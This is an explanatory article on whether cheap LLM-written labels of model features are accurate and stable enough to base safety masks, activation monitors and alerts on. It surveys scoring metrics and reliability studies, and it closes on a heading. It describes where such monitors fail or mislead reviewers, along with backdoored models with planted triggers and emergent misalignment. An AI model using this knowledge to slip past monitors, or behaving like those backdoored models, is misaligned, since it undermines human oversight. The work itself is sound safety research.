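# Are cheap automated explanations good enough to build AI safety controls on?

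## What are automated explanations, and which safety controls use them?

An automated explanation, or label, is a short description that one language model writes of an internal part of another. Typical examples are "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s", both from Feldhus and Kopf's (2025) survey of the field, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*. Researchers automate the work because a model has too many parts to describe by hand. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model.

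Some safety controls depend on knowing what a model's parts do. To remove dangerous knowledge, an engineer has to find where it sits in the model. To build a monitor that gives warnings, an engineer has to choose which parts to watch. Labels are the cheapest available guide for both tasks, but whether they are a good guide depends on exactly what they describe.

### Activations, neurons and features

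A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each layer of its computation, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A neuron is a unit that produces one of these numbers. Researchers commonly say a neuron fires when its number is positive.

Most neurons in a model fire on more than one subject, and the subjects are often unrelated. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. It therefore spreads a concept across many neurons as a fixed pattern of numbers, called a direction. When researchers treat a direction as one unit of meaning, they call it a feature.

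A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but three features: tourism, with direction (0.6, 0.8); legal citations, with direction (0.8, −0.6); and cats, with direction (1, 0). On some token the two neurons read 3.4 and 1.2. Then

(3.4, 1.2) = 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0.8, −0.6) + 0 × (1, 0)

The token scores 3 on tourism, 2 on legal citations and 0 on cats, as it might in a sentence about visa law. The first neuron's value of 3.4 is the sum of 1.8 from tourism and 1.6 from legal citations, so these scores can't be worked out from that neuron alone.

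In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. Researchers look for them with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network trained on many of the model's activations. It learns to approximate each activation h as h ≈ Dz, where D is a dictionary of feature directions and z is the list of scores, which is (3, 2, 0) in the toy case. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the total size of the scores, which pushes nearly all of them to zero. The dictionaries are large. One public set for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has about 16,000 features at each layer.

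However, more than one set of features can produce the same numbers. In the toy case, 1.5 × tourism + 2.5 × cats also gives (3.4, 1.2), and it uses just as few features. Real dictionaries have a similar problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, reports that often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the same autoencoder from a different random start, and that rare features vary most. A label therefore describes a unit that one training run happened to find, and the description can be sensible even if the model makes little use of that unit.

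### Ablation, steering and probes

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers change the feature in the middle of a run and measure how the output changes. Ablation removes the feature's contribution. In the toy case, ablating legal citations lowers its score from 2 to 0 and leaves (1.8, 2.4). The rest of the model then runs on those numbers. Steering adds to the feature's contribution. Raising legal citations from 2 to 8 gives (8.2, −2.4), and if the text that follows contains many more statutes and section numbers, the feature probably promotes legal language. One such test takes little compute, but the total grows quickly across millions of features.

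A probe is a small classifier that scores a model's activations for a concept without changing the model. Researchers train it on activations from examples they have already sorted, such as honest and deceptive answers. Those examples define what the score is supposed to mean, so a probe does not need a label from a language model. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model acts on it.

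### Two claims in one label

A feature label such as "tourism" can be accurate in two ways, and it can be accurate in one but not the other. Input accuracy is how well the label predicts which texts activate the feature. Output accuracy is how well it predicts what changing the feature does to the model's output.

The usual procedure for writing labels starts from texts that strongly activate the feature, so it gathers evidence only for the label's claim about inputs. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it turns the output towards war. The two topics are related (trade war, bidding war), but someone who had only the label "business competition" would not have predicted that effect.

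Gur-Arieh and colleagues also test each claim. For the input side, a language model uses the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the first group activates the feature more strongly on average, which is a low bar because any gap in the right direction counts. For the output side, they amplify the feature while the model continues open-ended beginnings such as "I think", then repeat this with two other features chosen at random. They give a judge model the label and the three sets of text and ask it to pick the set that matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

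Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an automated agent that writes separate descriptions of a feature's inputs and outputs. They examined 215 features of Gemma-2-2B for which both descriptions had passed their tests. For 70.7% of these features, the two descriptions did not express the same concept.

Most of the mismatches, 63.7% of all the features, were what Liu and colleagues call shifts, where the output differs from the input but is intelligibly connected to it. When the shift is small, the input label would for many purposes be a decent guess at the effect. For example, a feature that activates on tourism promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, and a feature for trucks promotes "freight" and "loading". Other shifts are larger, as with a feature that activates on the word "alone" and promotes "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". The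 remaining mismatches, 7% of all the features, had no established connection between input and output. One of these features activates on "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The researchers sorted the features partly by judgement, with a language model's help, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the range of cases. Knowing what activates a feature sometimes tells an engineer what the feature does, but the engineer cannot tell from the label whether a given feature is one of those cases.

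### Masks, monitors and alerts

How much this matters depends on which of three kinds of control the engineer wants to use the feature for. A mask is a chosen set of neurons, features or weights that engineers switch off, freeze or edit. A monitor reads activations while the model is in use and turns them into a risk score. An alert is a message sent to a person or another system when a monitor's score crosses a threshold.

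Suppose an engineer knows the "progress" feature only by that label. The feature may detect texts about progress very well, whatever effect it has on the model's output. But switching it off would probably not stop the model from discussing progress, because its known effect is on British usage. A reviewer who receives the message "progress feature active" learns something true about the text the model has been reading, but almost nothing about what it will write.

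The hypothesis is that a mask needs a true claim about effects, a monitor needs a reliable signal, and an alert needs a true description. The same label is therefore good enough for one control, wrong for another and only partly informative for the third. Real systems fit this hypothesis imperfectly.

**Masks.** In a mask, labels can be used to choose which parts to edit. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) presents PISCES, a method that removes a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or guns, from a model's weights. It first finds features tied to the concept. Each neuron in the layers that PISCES edits adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's running state when it fires. PISCES uses an SAE to find which of those lists contain the chosen features, sets the scores of those features to negative values, rebuilds the lists and writes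 them back into the model. Accuracy on questions about the erased concept fell to as low as 7.7%.

Barez and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary dictionary of four features, where the dangerous ones are easy to pick out by reading descriptions such as "furniture such as chairs and tables" and chemicals for making explosives. To build their working mask, the researchers instead computed which words each feature promotes or suppresses most, kept the features whose words clustered around the concept, and checked the selection by hand. They used this evidence rather than labels from activating texts because earlier work had found it better at predicting a feature's effects.

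A mask can also act during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) addresses emergent misalignment, in which training a model further on a narrow task leads to bad behaviour well outside that task. The method finds a small set of features that reliably control the bad behaviour and discourages increases in their strength during training. This reduced the misalignment by up to 95%, but the misalignment returned with prolonged training, apparently through other features or layers. So a mask may fail even when the claim about what a feature does is true, if other parts of the model can come to produce the same behaviour.

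**Monitors** can be built by using labels to choose which signals to watch. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) gives a simple example, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". Each of ten SAE features had a preferred name, and the monitor raised a flag when the feature's activation passed a threshold. All ten features had a ROC-AUC of 1.00, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one.

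A plain text search for "Mary" would also have scored 1.00, because none of the negative prompts contained the name. The result therefore can't show whether the feature represents Mary as the recipient or any mention of Mary. That difference doesn't matter for the monitor's purpose on those prompts, but it would matter a good deal on prompts that mention Mary in some other role.

Language models have also begun to help choose the features. *SAFER* (2025) studies a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. *SAFER* ranks the reward model's features by how differently they activate on preferred and rejected answers, then has GPT-4o rate the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, because human annotation is expensive.

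A monitor can work without a claim about effects. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues on models with a deliberately planted harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. A probe made from simple pairs, such as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answers yes and no, picked out the triggered cases with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, without explaining how the behaviour works. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes gave a usable signal that a model was about to state a falsehood, but steering did not correct the error in any of the seven models tested. In all but the smallest models, the model's output confidence was at least as good a signal as the probe. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have moved from diagnosis to active safety monitoring.

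Even a feature with an accurate label can fail to activate in some cases the label covers. Barez and colleagues discuss a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. The label may fairly summarize the cases in which the feature does activate, but a monitor built on that feature would still miss some of the cases it was meant to catch.

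**Alerts.** In an alert, the label describes what the monitor found. Barez and colleagues sketch a hypothetical system that watches a model for bomb-making instructions. At each token, it breaks the model's activations into features, labels each one and traces which features influence which. A separate monitoring model reads the result. If features labelled "explosives" activate features labelled "potassium nitrate", and these affect the next word, the system pauses the output, records what it found and requests human review.

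The monitoring model relies on the labels to decide whether to stop, and the human reviewer relies on the same labels to judge whether stopping was right. A wrong label would mislead both in the same direction, so the review would be a weaker check than it appears.

The wording of the message determines which of a label's two claims must be true. "The conversation concerns explosives" requires only input accuracy, but "The model is drawing on knowledge of explosives to write this answer" is a causal claim, which a label written from activating texts does not establish. Researchers can be modest about the labels they use. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use software tools, labels a few features to help readers follow its tables of probe results, and calls the labels "brief interpretability anchors" rather than definitive names. That standard is reasonable for a table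 in a paper, but a reviewer who has minutes to decide whether to cut off a user or withdraw a model needs more reliable labels.

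## How does a language model write and score a label?

The standard procedure uses three models. Researchers first run a large collection of texts through the model they want to study and record how strongly each feature activates on each token. For each feature, they select texts on which it activates strongly. A second model, the explainer, reads those texts and writes a label for what they have in common. A third model, the scorer, reads the label and predicts where the feature activates in test texts. The label's score measures how closely these predictions match the recorded activations, so a high score is evidence of input accuracy only.

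### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure, using GPT-4 to write and score labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of class notes on the work, reports that strongly activating texts led to better labels than random texts did. This is plausible because most random texts don't activate the neuron or feature being labelled. In one SAE with 65,536 features, for example, only about 160 are active on a typical token, so the average feature is active on about one token in 400.

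In the first results, OpenAI reported that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, had labels scoring at least 0.8 out of 1. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Labels scored poorly partly because neurons often respond to several unrelated subjects. Researchers soon applied the same procedure to SAE features.

Bills and colleagues also designed a causal score. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the ones GPT-4 had predicted from the label, ran the rest of the model, and measured how much its output changed. This took a lot of compute, so they mostly relied on the correlation between predicted and real activations, which they judged a reasonable proxy for the causal score.

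Even the cheap version cost too much for a large dictionary of features. In July 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released an open pipeline that cut the cost in two ways. The explainer no longer reads a number beside every token, because the pipeline puts brackets around the activating tokens instead. The scorer no longer predicts a number for every token, but answers yes or no about each text. Testing a label on five texts took about 24,000 tokens of input under the old method and fewer than 800 under the new one. EleutherAI published these prices per million features:

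| Task | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Write one label per feature | $160 | $3,400 |
| Test each label on five texts, yes-or-no answers | $125 | $2,540 |
| Test each label on five texts, a number for every token | $4,700 | $96,000 |

EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could handle 1.5 million features of GPT-2 for $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model, or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That is about a tenth of a cent per feature with Llama and half a cent with Claude. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000, or 13 cents per feature.

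These figures are a little low. At the listed rates, $8,500 pays for roughly one label and one test on five texts per feature. In its own experiments, EleutherAI tested each label on 70 texts. That takes 14 test calls per label and would raise the bill with Claude to about $58,000, which is still only four cents a feature.

The choice of texts affects the label as well as the price. When EleutherAI showed the explainer only the texts that activated the feature most strongly, the labels were too narrow and fitted weaker activations badly. Labels based on texts from the whole range of activations scored better. Asking the explainer to reason step by step, or giving it extra information about the feature, did not significantly improve the labels and often made them vaguer.

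### Simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity

Several methods can turn the scorer's answers into a number. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared the four that matter most here.

In simulation, the original method of Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

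In detection, the scorer reads whole texts, some of which activate the feature, and decides which ones fit the label. The score is a ROC-AUC, so 0.5 is chance. When the scorer outputs only yes or no, the ROC-AUC is the average of the share of activating texts it accepts and the share of other texts it rejects.

Fuzzing tests a label on tokens within a text. The researchers put brackets around some tokens, sometimes the ones that activate the feature and sometimes others, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. A label that captures the general topic of a text but points to the wrong words can do well on detection and badly on fuzzing.

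Purity measures whether the feature activates most strongly on texts that express the concept in the label. The scorer rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the researchers discard the doubtful texts rated 1. They rank the rest from strongest to weakest activation. For each text that expresses the concept, they compute the share of texts from the top of the ranking through that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If three texts express the concept and they rank first, second and fourth, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the purity is 0.92.

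### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose a collection has 100,000 texts, of which 1,000 contain "stop". The word follows "don't" in 80 of these and "won't" in 20, and the feature activates only on those 100 texts.

A small detection test might use ten random texts and ten activating texts, of which eight contain "don't stop" and two contain "won't stop". The label "the word 'stop'" is far too broad, but the scorer accepts all ten activating texts. It also rejects all ten random texts, because only about one text in 100 contains "stop" and ten random ones will usually contain none. The label scores (10/10 + 10/10)/2 = 1.00, the same as the correct label. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The scorer accepts eight of the ten activating texts and rejects all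 ten random texts, for a score of (8/10 + 10/10)/2 = 0.90. If all ten activating texts had happened to contain "don't stop", the narrow label would have scored 1.00 too.

The same calculation on the whole collection shows that more test texts do not solve the problem. Precision here is the share of texts fitting the label that also activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating texts that fit the label. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

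| Label | Detection, 20 texts | ROC-AUC, all texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "stop" | 1.00 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

An engineer who trusted the broad label would expect the feature to activate on 1,000 texts, but it would activate on only 100. Yet the broad label scores well above the narrow one on ROC-AUC. The 900 texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature are a small fraction of the 99,900 non-activating texts, so they hardly affect the score.

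*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) turns this kind of example into two general tests of the metrics. Both start with a neuron and a correct record of which inputs contain its concept. The Missing Labels Test deletes half of the positive entries at random, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The Extra Labels Test adds false positive entries at random until the number of positives has doubled, which imitates a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the damaged record a lower score. To pass, the score only has to fall by 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons.

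Most of the 18 metrics failed. The researchers ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised neurons that match a concept perfectly.

| Result | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, area under the precision-recall curve |
| Failed Extra Labels, so too kind to broad labels | Recall, ROC-AUC, balanced accuracy, correlation on "top-and-random" texts |
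| Failed Missing Labels, so too kind to narrow labels | Precision, difference in mean activation, and versions of ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy that treat the activation as the prediction |
| Failed both | Plain accuracy, rank correlation |

Two further metrics gave inconclusive results. One of them is closely related to purity.

Most of the failures occur because the concepts are rare. If a concept appears in 100 texts out of a million, and a label fits all of those and 100 others, half of the label's matches are wrong. Correlation falls from 1 to about 0.71, but ROC-AUC falls by only 0.00005. For concepts in more than a tenth of the inputs, every metric except recall passed the Extra Labels Test. SAE features are rare by design, so these metrics tend to fail where researchers now use them most.

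The failing metrics include ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy, one of which is normally used for detection. Simulation uses correlation, which is sound on a random sample but fails on a top-and-random sample, which mixes a feature's strongest texts with random ones. Bills and colleagues reported correlation on both. The top-and-random sample leaves out nearly all the texts that would show that a label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this omission explains why *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident GPT-4 labels.

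The input test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, with sentences written to fit the label, has the opposite weakness. Given the label "'stop' after 'don't'", a model would write five sentences with "don't stop". All five would activate the feature, so the label would pass. The test would not show that "won't stop" activates the feature too.

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the metrics on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They scored many pairings of neurons and descriptions and measured how reliably each metric ranked the correct pairs highest, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best, at 0.88, compared with 0.77 for ROC-AUC and 0.66 for correlation on top-and-random samples. These neurons may be easier to describe than those in the middle of a model, and passing the two sanity tests doesn't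 prove that a metric is good. Still, a metric that cannot distinguish a correct record from one with twice as many positives is poor evidence that a label is precise.

Better test texts would help. EleutherAI acknowledged that random texts make weak counterexamples and tried using texts that activate features with similar directions instead. For the "stop" feature, these might include texts with "stop" in other contexts, which would show that the label is too broad. The first version of this method did not properly account for similar features that activate on the same text, and EleutherAI put the results in an appendix.

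### Does a label get the same score twice?

Even a well-chosen metric is of little use if its result depends on chance. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much the four scores change when a researcher changes an arbitrary choice and repeats the procedure. They used SAEs for two language models: Pythia-160M, which is very small, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about 50 times larger. They used Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout.

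They varied four things, one at a time:

- the collection of texts (the Pile, a broad mixture on which the SAEs were trained; C4, which is cleaned web text; Wikipedia; and computer code from GitHub)
- the random draw of activating texts, with five draws of ten texts from each feature's 100 strongest
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases)

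Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

The ICC is 1 if every feature gets the same score in every repetition. It is about 0 if a feature's score varies as much between repetitions as scores vary between features, and estimates can be slightly negative. By convention, a value under 0.5 is poor and one over 0.75 is good. In each cell, the first number is for Pythia and the second is for Apertus.

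| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

The wording of a label makes little difference to three of the four scores. Fuzzing is the exception, probably because its averages are barely above chance, between 0.51 and 0.57 in every condition, so the score contains little besides noise. The collection of texts matters a great deal. Some low reliability across collections is to be expected, because a feature for legal citations, for example, may have nothing to respond to in computer code. But reliability was also poor between the Pile and C4, which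 are both general text.

That explanation doesn't apply to the random draw, because all five draws come from the same feature's strongest texts in the same collection. Even so, no metric on either model reached 0.5.

For example, the explainer gave one Pythia feature the same label, "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", on three of the five draws, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73 and −0.01. On the other two draws the labels were nearly the same, and the scores were 0.50 and −0.18. A researcher who compared only the labels would have missed this variation. The detection score was 0.65 on all five draws, but it is based on 20 yes-or-no answers and can only move in steps of 0.05, so smaller differences would not show.

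For anyone building a safety control, the ranking of features matters more than any single feature's score. An engineer might label a whole dictionary and keep the ten features with the best scores. Van der Ben and colleagues therefore compared the ten highest-scoring features on each draw with those on every other draw, and divided the overlap by the overlap expected by chance.

| Overlap of the top ten between draws (1 = chance) | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
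|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.8 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Apertus-8B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.2 |

Two lists of ten features chosen at random from Pythia's 239 or Apertus's 159 would share less than one feature on average. So for simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features on one draw were almost entirely different from the ten best on another. Fuzzing did clearly better than chance, but its lists still shared only two or three features out of ten.

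The simulation results warrant particular caution. If the draws were interchangeable, the average score over all features should be about the same on each, and two different models should not rank the draws in the same order. On Pythia, the average ranged from 0.52 on the third draw to −0.12 on the fifth. On Apertus, it ranged from 0.46 to −0.13, with the five draws in the same order. Something in the set-up, such as the order of the texts, probably pushed all the scores up or down together. The researchers' printed prompt also calls for one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 predict every token. Some of the instability may therefore be specific to this version of simulation. However, the common shift cannot explain all of the instability, because moving every score by the same amount would leave the top ten unchanged.

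The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers about 250 features per experiment, one layer in each model and a single scorer. It tests whether scores are repeatable, but not whether they are valid. A score could repeat perfectly and still favour labels that are too broad, as ROC-AUC does. An unstable score also doesn't show that a label is wrong, and the algebra label may well be right.

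Averaging scores over several draws would partly solve the problem. The usual formula for the reliability of an average implies that detection would reach an ICC of 0.5 after about five draws on Pythia and 13 on Apertus. At a few cents per feature or less, that is affordable for a shortlist and perhaps for a whole dictionary. It would not make simulation or purity reliable as tested here, because averaging cannot recover a difference between features that the individual scores do not contain. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend at least repeating the scoring on several draws and reporting how well the results agree. They would treat an ICC under 0.5, or a top-ten overlap under twice chance, as a warning. None of the four scores clears both thresholds across draws on either model.

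### What human evaluation costs

People can judge the labels instead. Most human studies show raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the label fits them. This is cheap, but it measures only recall, so the label "animal" gets a perfect score for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that computing the correlation for a single label exactly would cost about $600. They studied image models and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $0.004 to judge whether one image shows one concept. The exact calculation would require three workers to judge every image in a standard collection of 50,000.

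The answers would also be noisy. Workers answered incorrectly about 13% of the time, which is a serious problem when the concept is rare. If ten images in 1,000 show a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about nine of them and wrongly mark about 129 others.

The researchers addressed both problems with SigLIP, a cheap image-recognition model. They used it to select the images most likely to affect the result, then weighted the answers to correct for the selection. They also combined the workers' answers by Bayes' rule, starting from an estimate of how likely the image was to contain the concept. If that estimate is 1%, one "yes" from a worker with a 13% error rate raises the probability to only about 6%, and a second "yes" raises it to about 31%. With 90 images per label and two workers per image, the cost fell to $0.72 per label, and the expected error in the correlation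 was 12% to 16%.

*Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, reports cutting the cost of evaluation by a factor of about 40, by using one-thirteenth as many images and a third as many ratings per image. The first version of the study put the factor at about 150. A published summary of the paper gives the cost of the full evaluation as $2,160, down from about $90,000.

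Having people judge labels for 1.5 million features at $0.72 each would cost about $1.1 million, nearly 20 times as much as writing and testing them all on 70 texts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is rough, because people take longer to judge a passage of text than an image. But judging a random sample of 1,000 labels would cost $720, so human judgement is a practical way to audit an automated scorer, if not to replace it.

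The 2025 version of the study included such an audit on image models. Human raters put five labelling methods in nearly the same order as a fully automated score had. That agreement is between averages over 100 neurons per model, so the scores for individual neurons could still be very unreliable. Surprisingly, MAIA, an automated agent that creates and edits images to test its own guesses, produced worse labels than two much simpler methods, despite costing roughly $0.65 to $1.16 per neuron to run.

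Crowd workers also lack the expertise to judge some labels that matter for safety. They can recognise a lizard, but few could tell whether a passage describes a step in making a nerve agent. Oikarinen and colleagues note that labels in specialised fields may need expert raters, who would cost more than $0.004 a judgement.

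## How accurately do labels say when a feature is active?

Even the highest-scoring labels from OpenAI's 2023 project were often wrong about when a neuron fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang and colleagues tested the labels of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons, sampled at random from those whose labels had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. They had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and write a sentence around each one, to see whether the neuron fired on them. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge which of them fit the label, to see whether the neuron fired on anything else. They checked the test sentences by hand and found that over 95% were valid.

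On average, the neuron fired on 64% of the test sentences that fit its label (precision), and the label fitted only 50% of the test sentences on which the neuron fired (recall). The average F1 was 0.56. The labels carried some information, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of zero. But GPT-4's own score did not predict which of the 300 labels were better, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This may be partly because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, these results give no reason to expect that raising the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 would select more accurate labels.

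These percentages come from sentences chosen to expose mistakes, so the rates in ordinary text would be different. The test also counted any activation above zero as firing, so a faint response to an unrelated word counted against the label as much as a strong one.

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test. Given "The capital of Canada is", GPT-2 XL continues with "Ottawa". They ran the model on a second prompt about another country, recorded the values of neurons with labels about places, and inserted those values into the first run. If these neurons carry the location, the answer should change to the other country's capital. They repeated this with 256 pairs of prompts for each of several tasks, which involved numbers, verbs, places, names, times and plurals.

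On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random, though those chosen by labels about numbers did better than chance. Choosing neurons by measuring which were active on the relevant words and inactive on others worked far better than either method. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this measure accounted for 80% of the causal effect. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour on any task, so the poor results are partly due to using neurons as the unit, rather than to GPT-4's descriptions of them.

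Labels improved as researchers moved to SAE features, stronger explainers and a wider range of texts, but both kinds of input error remain.

### Labels that omit and labels that overreach

One of the 300 neurons was labeled "days of the week", but it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when the word "on" came before them. The label omits this behavior. The label is also too broad, because the neuron stayed silent on some days of the week when "on" did not come before them, as in a sentence beginning "Thursday is usually reserved for". In a monitor, omissions cause false alarms, and labels that are too broad cause missed cases.

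Both errors here occur because the neuron responds partly to the word "on". A label such as "days and websites after 'on'" would fix most of the problem. Other omissions are harder to fix. Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels with this kind of error and found at least six where the neuron also fired on the opposite of its label. For example, a neuron labeled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements" responded about as strongly to "major", "enormous" and "profound". In most of the 100 cases, the texts that the label missed had no clear relation to it, though they often shared a topic with each other.

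SAE features have this problem too. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's best-known results on features, using public SAEs for Llama 3.1, an open model. They reproduced the basic steps of finding features and steering with them, but some activations did not match the features' apparent meaning, as in the title's example. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so that feature may partly detect spelling.

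Ronge and colleagues also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. SAE training doesn't limit how similar two features can be, so a dictionary can contain several that the label "coffee" would fit. Even if each label is fair on its own, an engineer might not be able to tell from the labels which feature to watch.

The texts that activate a feature most strongly can't reveal overreach, because the feature fired on all of them. They also tend to leave out the cases that a label omits. If "on Facebook" activated the neuron half as strongly as "on Wednesday", the 20 strongest texts might all contain "on" followed by a day.

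Adding a few random texts hardly helps to catch labels that are too broad, as the label "stop" showed. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "year 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, a test using OpenAI's mix of five top texts and five random ones would miss the error about 199 times out of 200.

### How well do published labels fit?

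Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, built a test that separates these errors for labels already in public use. It has four measures:

- **Clarity.** A language model writes texts that fit the label. Clarity is high if these activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
- **Responsiveness.** A language model rates real texts, some from the top of the feature's range and some from lower down, for whether they express the concept. Responsiveness is high if the ones that do have stronger activations.
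- **Purity.** This uses the same rated texts, and is high if the strongest activations occur only on texts that express the concept.
- **Faithfulness.** The researchers change the feature's strength while the model writes, and measure how much more often the concept then appears.

The first two are versions of ROC-AUC, rescaled so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clarity tests for overreach, and purity tests for omissions. Purity also improves on the 2023 test by covering every possible threshold for "firing" rather than a single cut-off at zero.

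The researchers applied the measures to 1,000 random features from one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They compared labels from Neuronpedia, a public website of model features, with labels they produced with improved prompts.

| Labels | Features in dictionary | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
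| Improved prompts | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Improved prompts | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Clarity is the lowest of the three scores in every row. A score of 0.43 means that a text written to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than a random text only about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the larger dictionary, it does so about 65% of the time. Faithfulness was even lower, at around 0.2 or less for all four sets of labels.

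A label can score badly on clarity and well on the other measures. For example, one feature activates on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having ten years of experience under one's belt, and its label is "belt". Real texts that activate it strongly contain the word "belt", so responsiveness and purity are high. But a model given only the label will write about trousers and leather, which will not activate the feature, so clarity is low.

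A low clarity score therefore has two possible causes. The label may be imprecise, as with "belt", in which case a better label solves the problem. Or the feature may have poor sensitivity, which means that it fails to activate on many texts similar to those that activate it. For example, the feature for words beginning with S does not activate on "short". No brief label would describe this feature accurately, because an accurate one would have to list the exceptions to the rule. An engineer who wants a monitor has to replace or supplement such a feature.

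Puri and colleagues found that labels for neurons and SAE features tend to fail in different ways. With the same labelling method, labels for Gemma's neurons had higher clarity than labels for SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). SAE features respond to a narrower range of subjects, as their designers intended, but a narrow subject is harder to describe briefly. This may also be why the larger dictionary has worse labels. Those worse labels are a drawback for safety work, where a larger dictionary is meant to provide a separate feature for something as specific as one step in making a weapon.

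The comparison also supports the earlier finding about scores. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, the labels in the top tenth by simulation score were only marginally better than the full sample on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse on purity.

These measures depend on a language model's ratings, which add noise. GPT-4o mini, the cheaper model that did most of the rating, agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of the texts where GPT-4o rated the concept as absent, but on only 79% of those where GPT-4o rated it as clearly present. Some of the apparent errors in the labels are therefore probably rating errors.

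### Partly random features get good labels too

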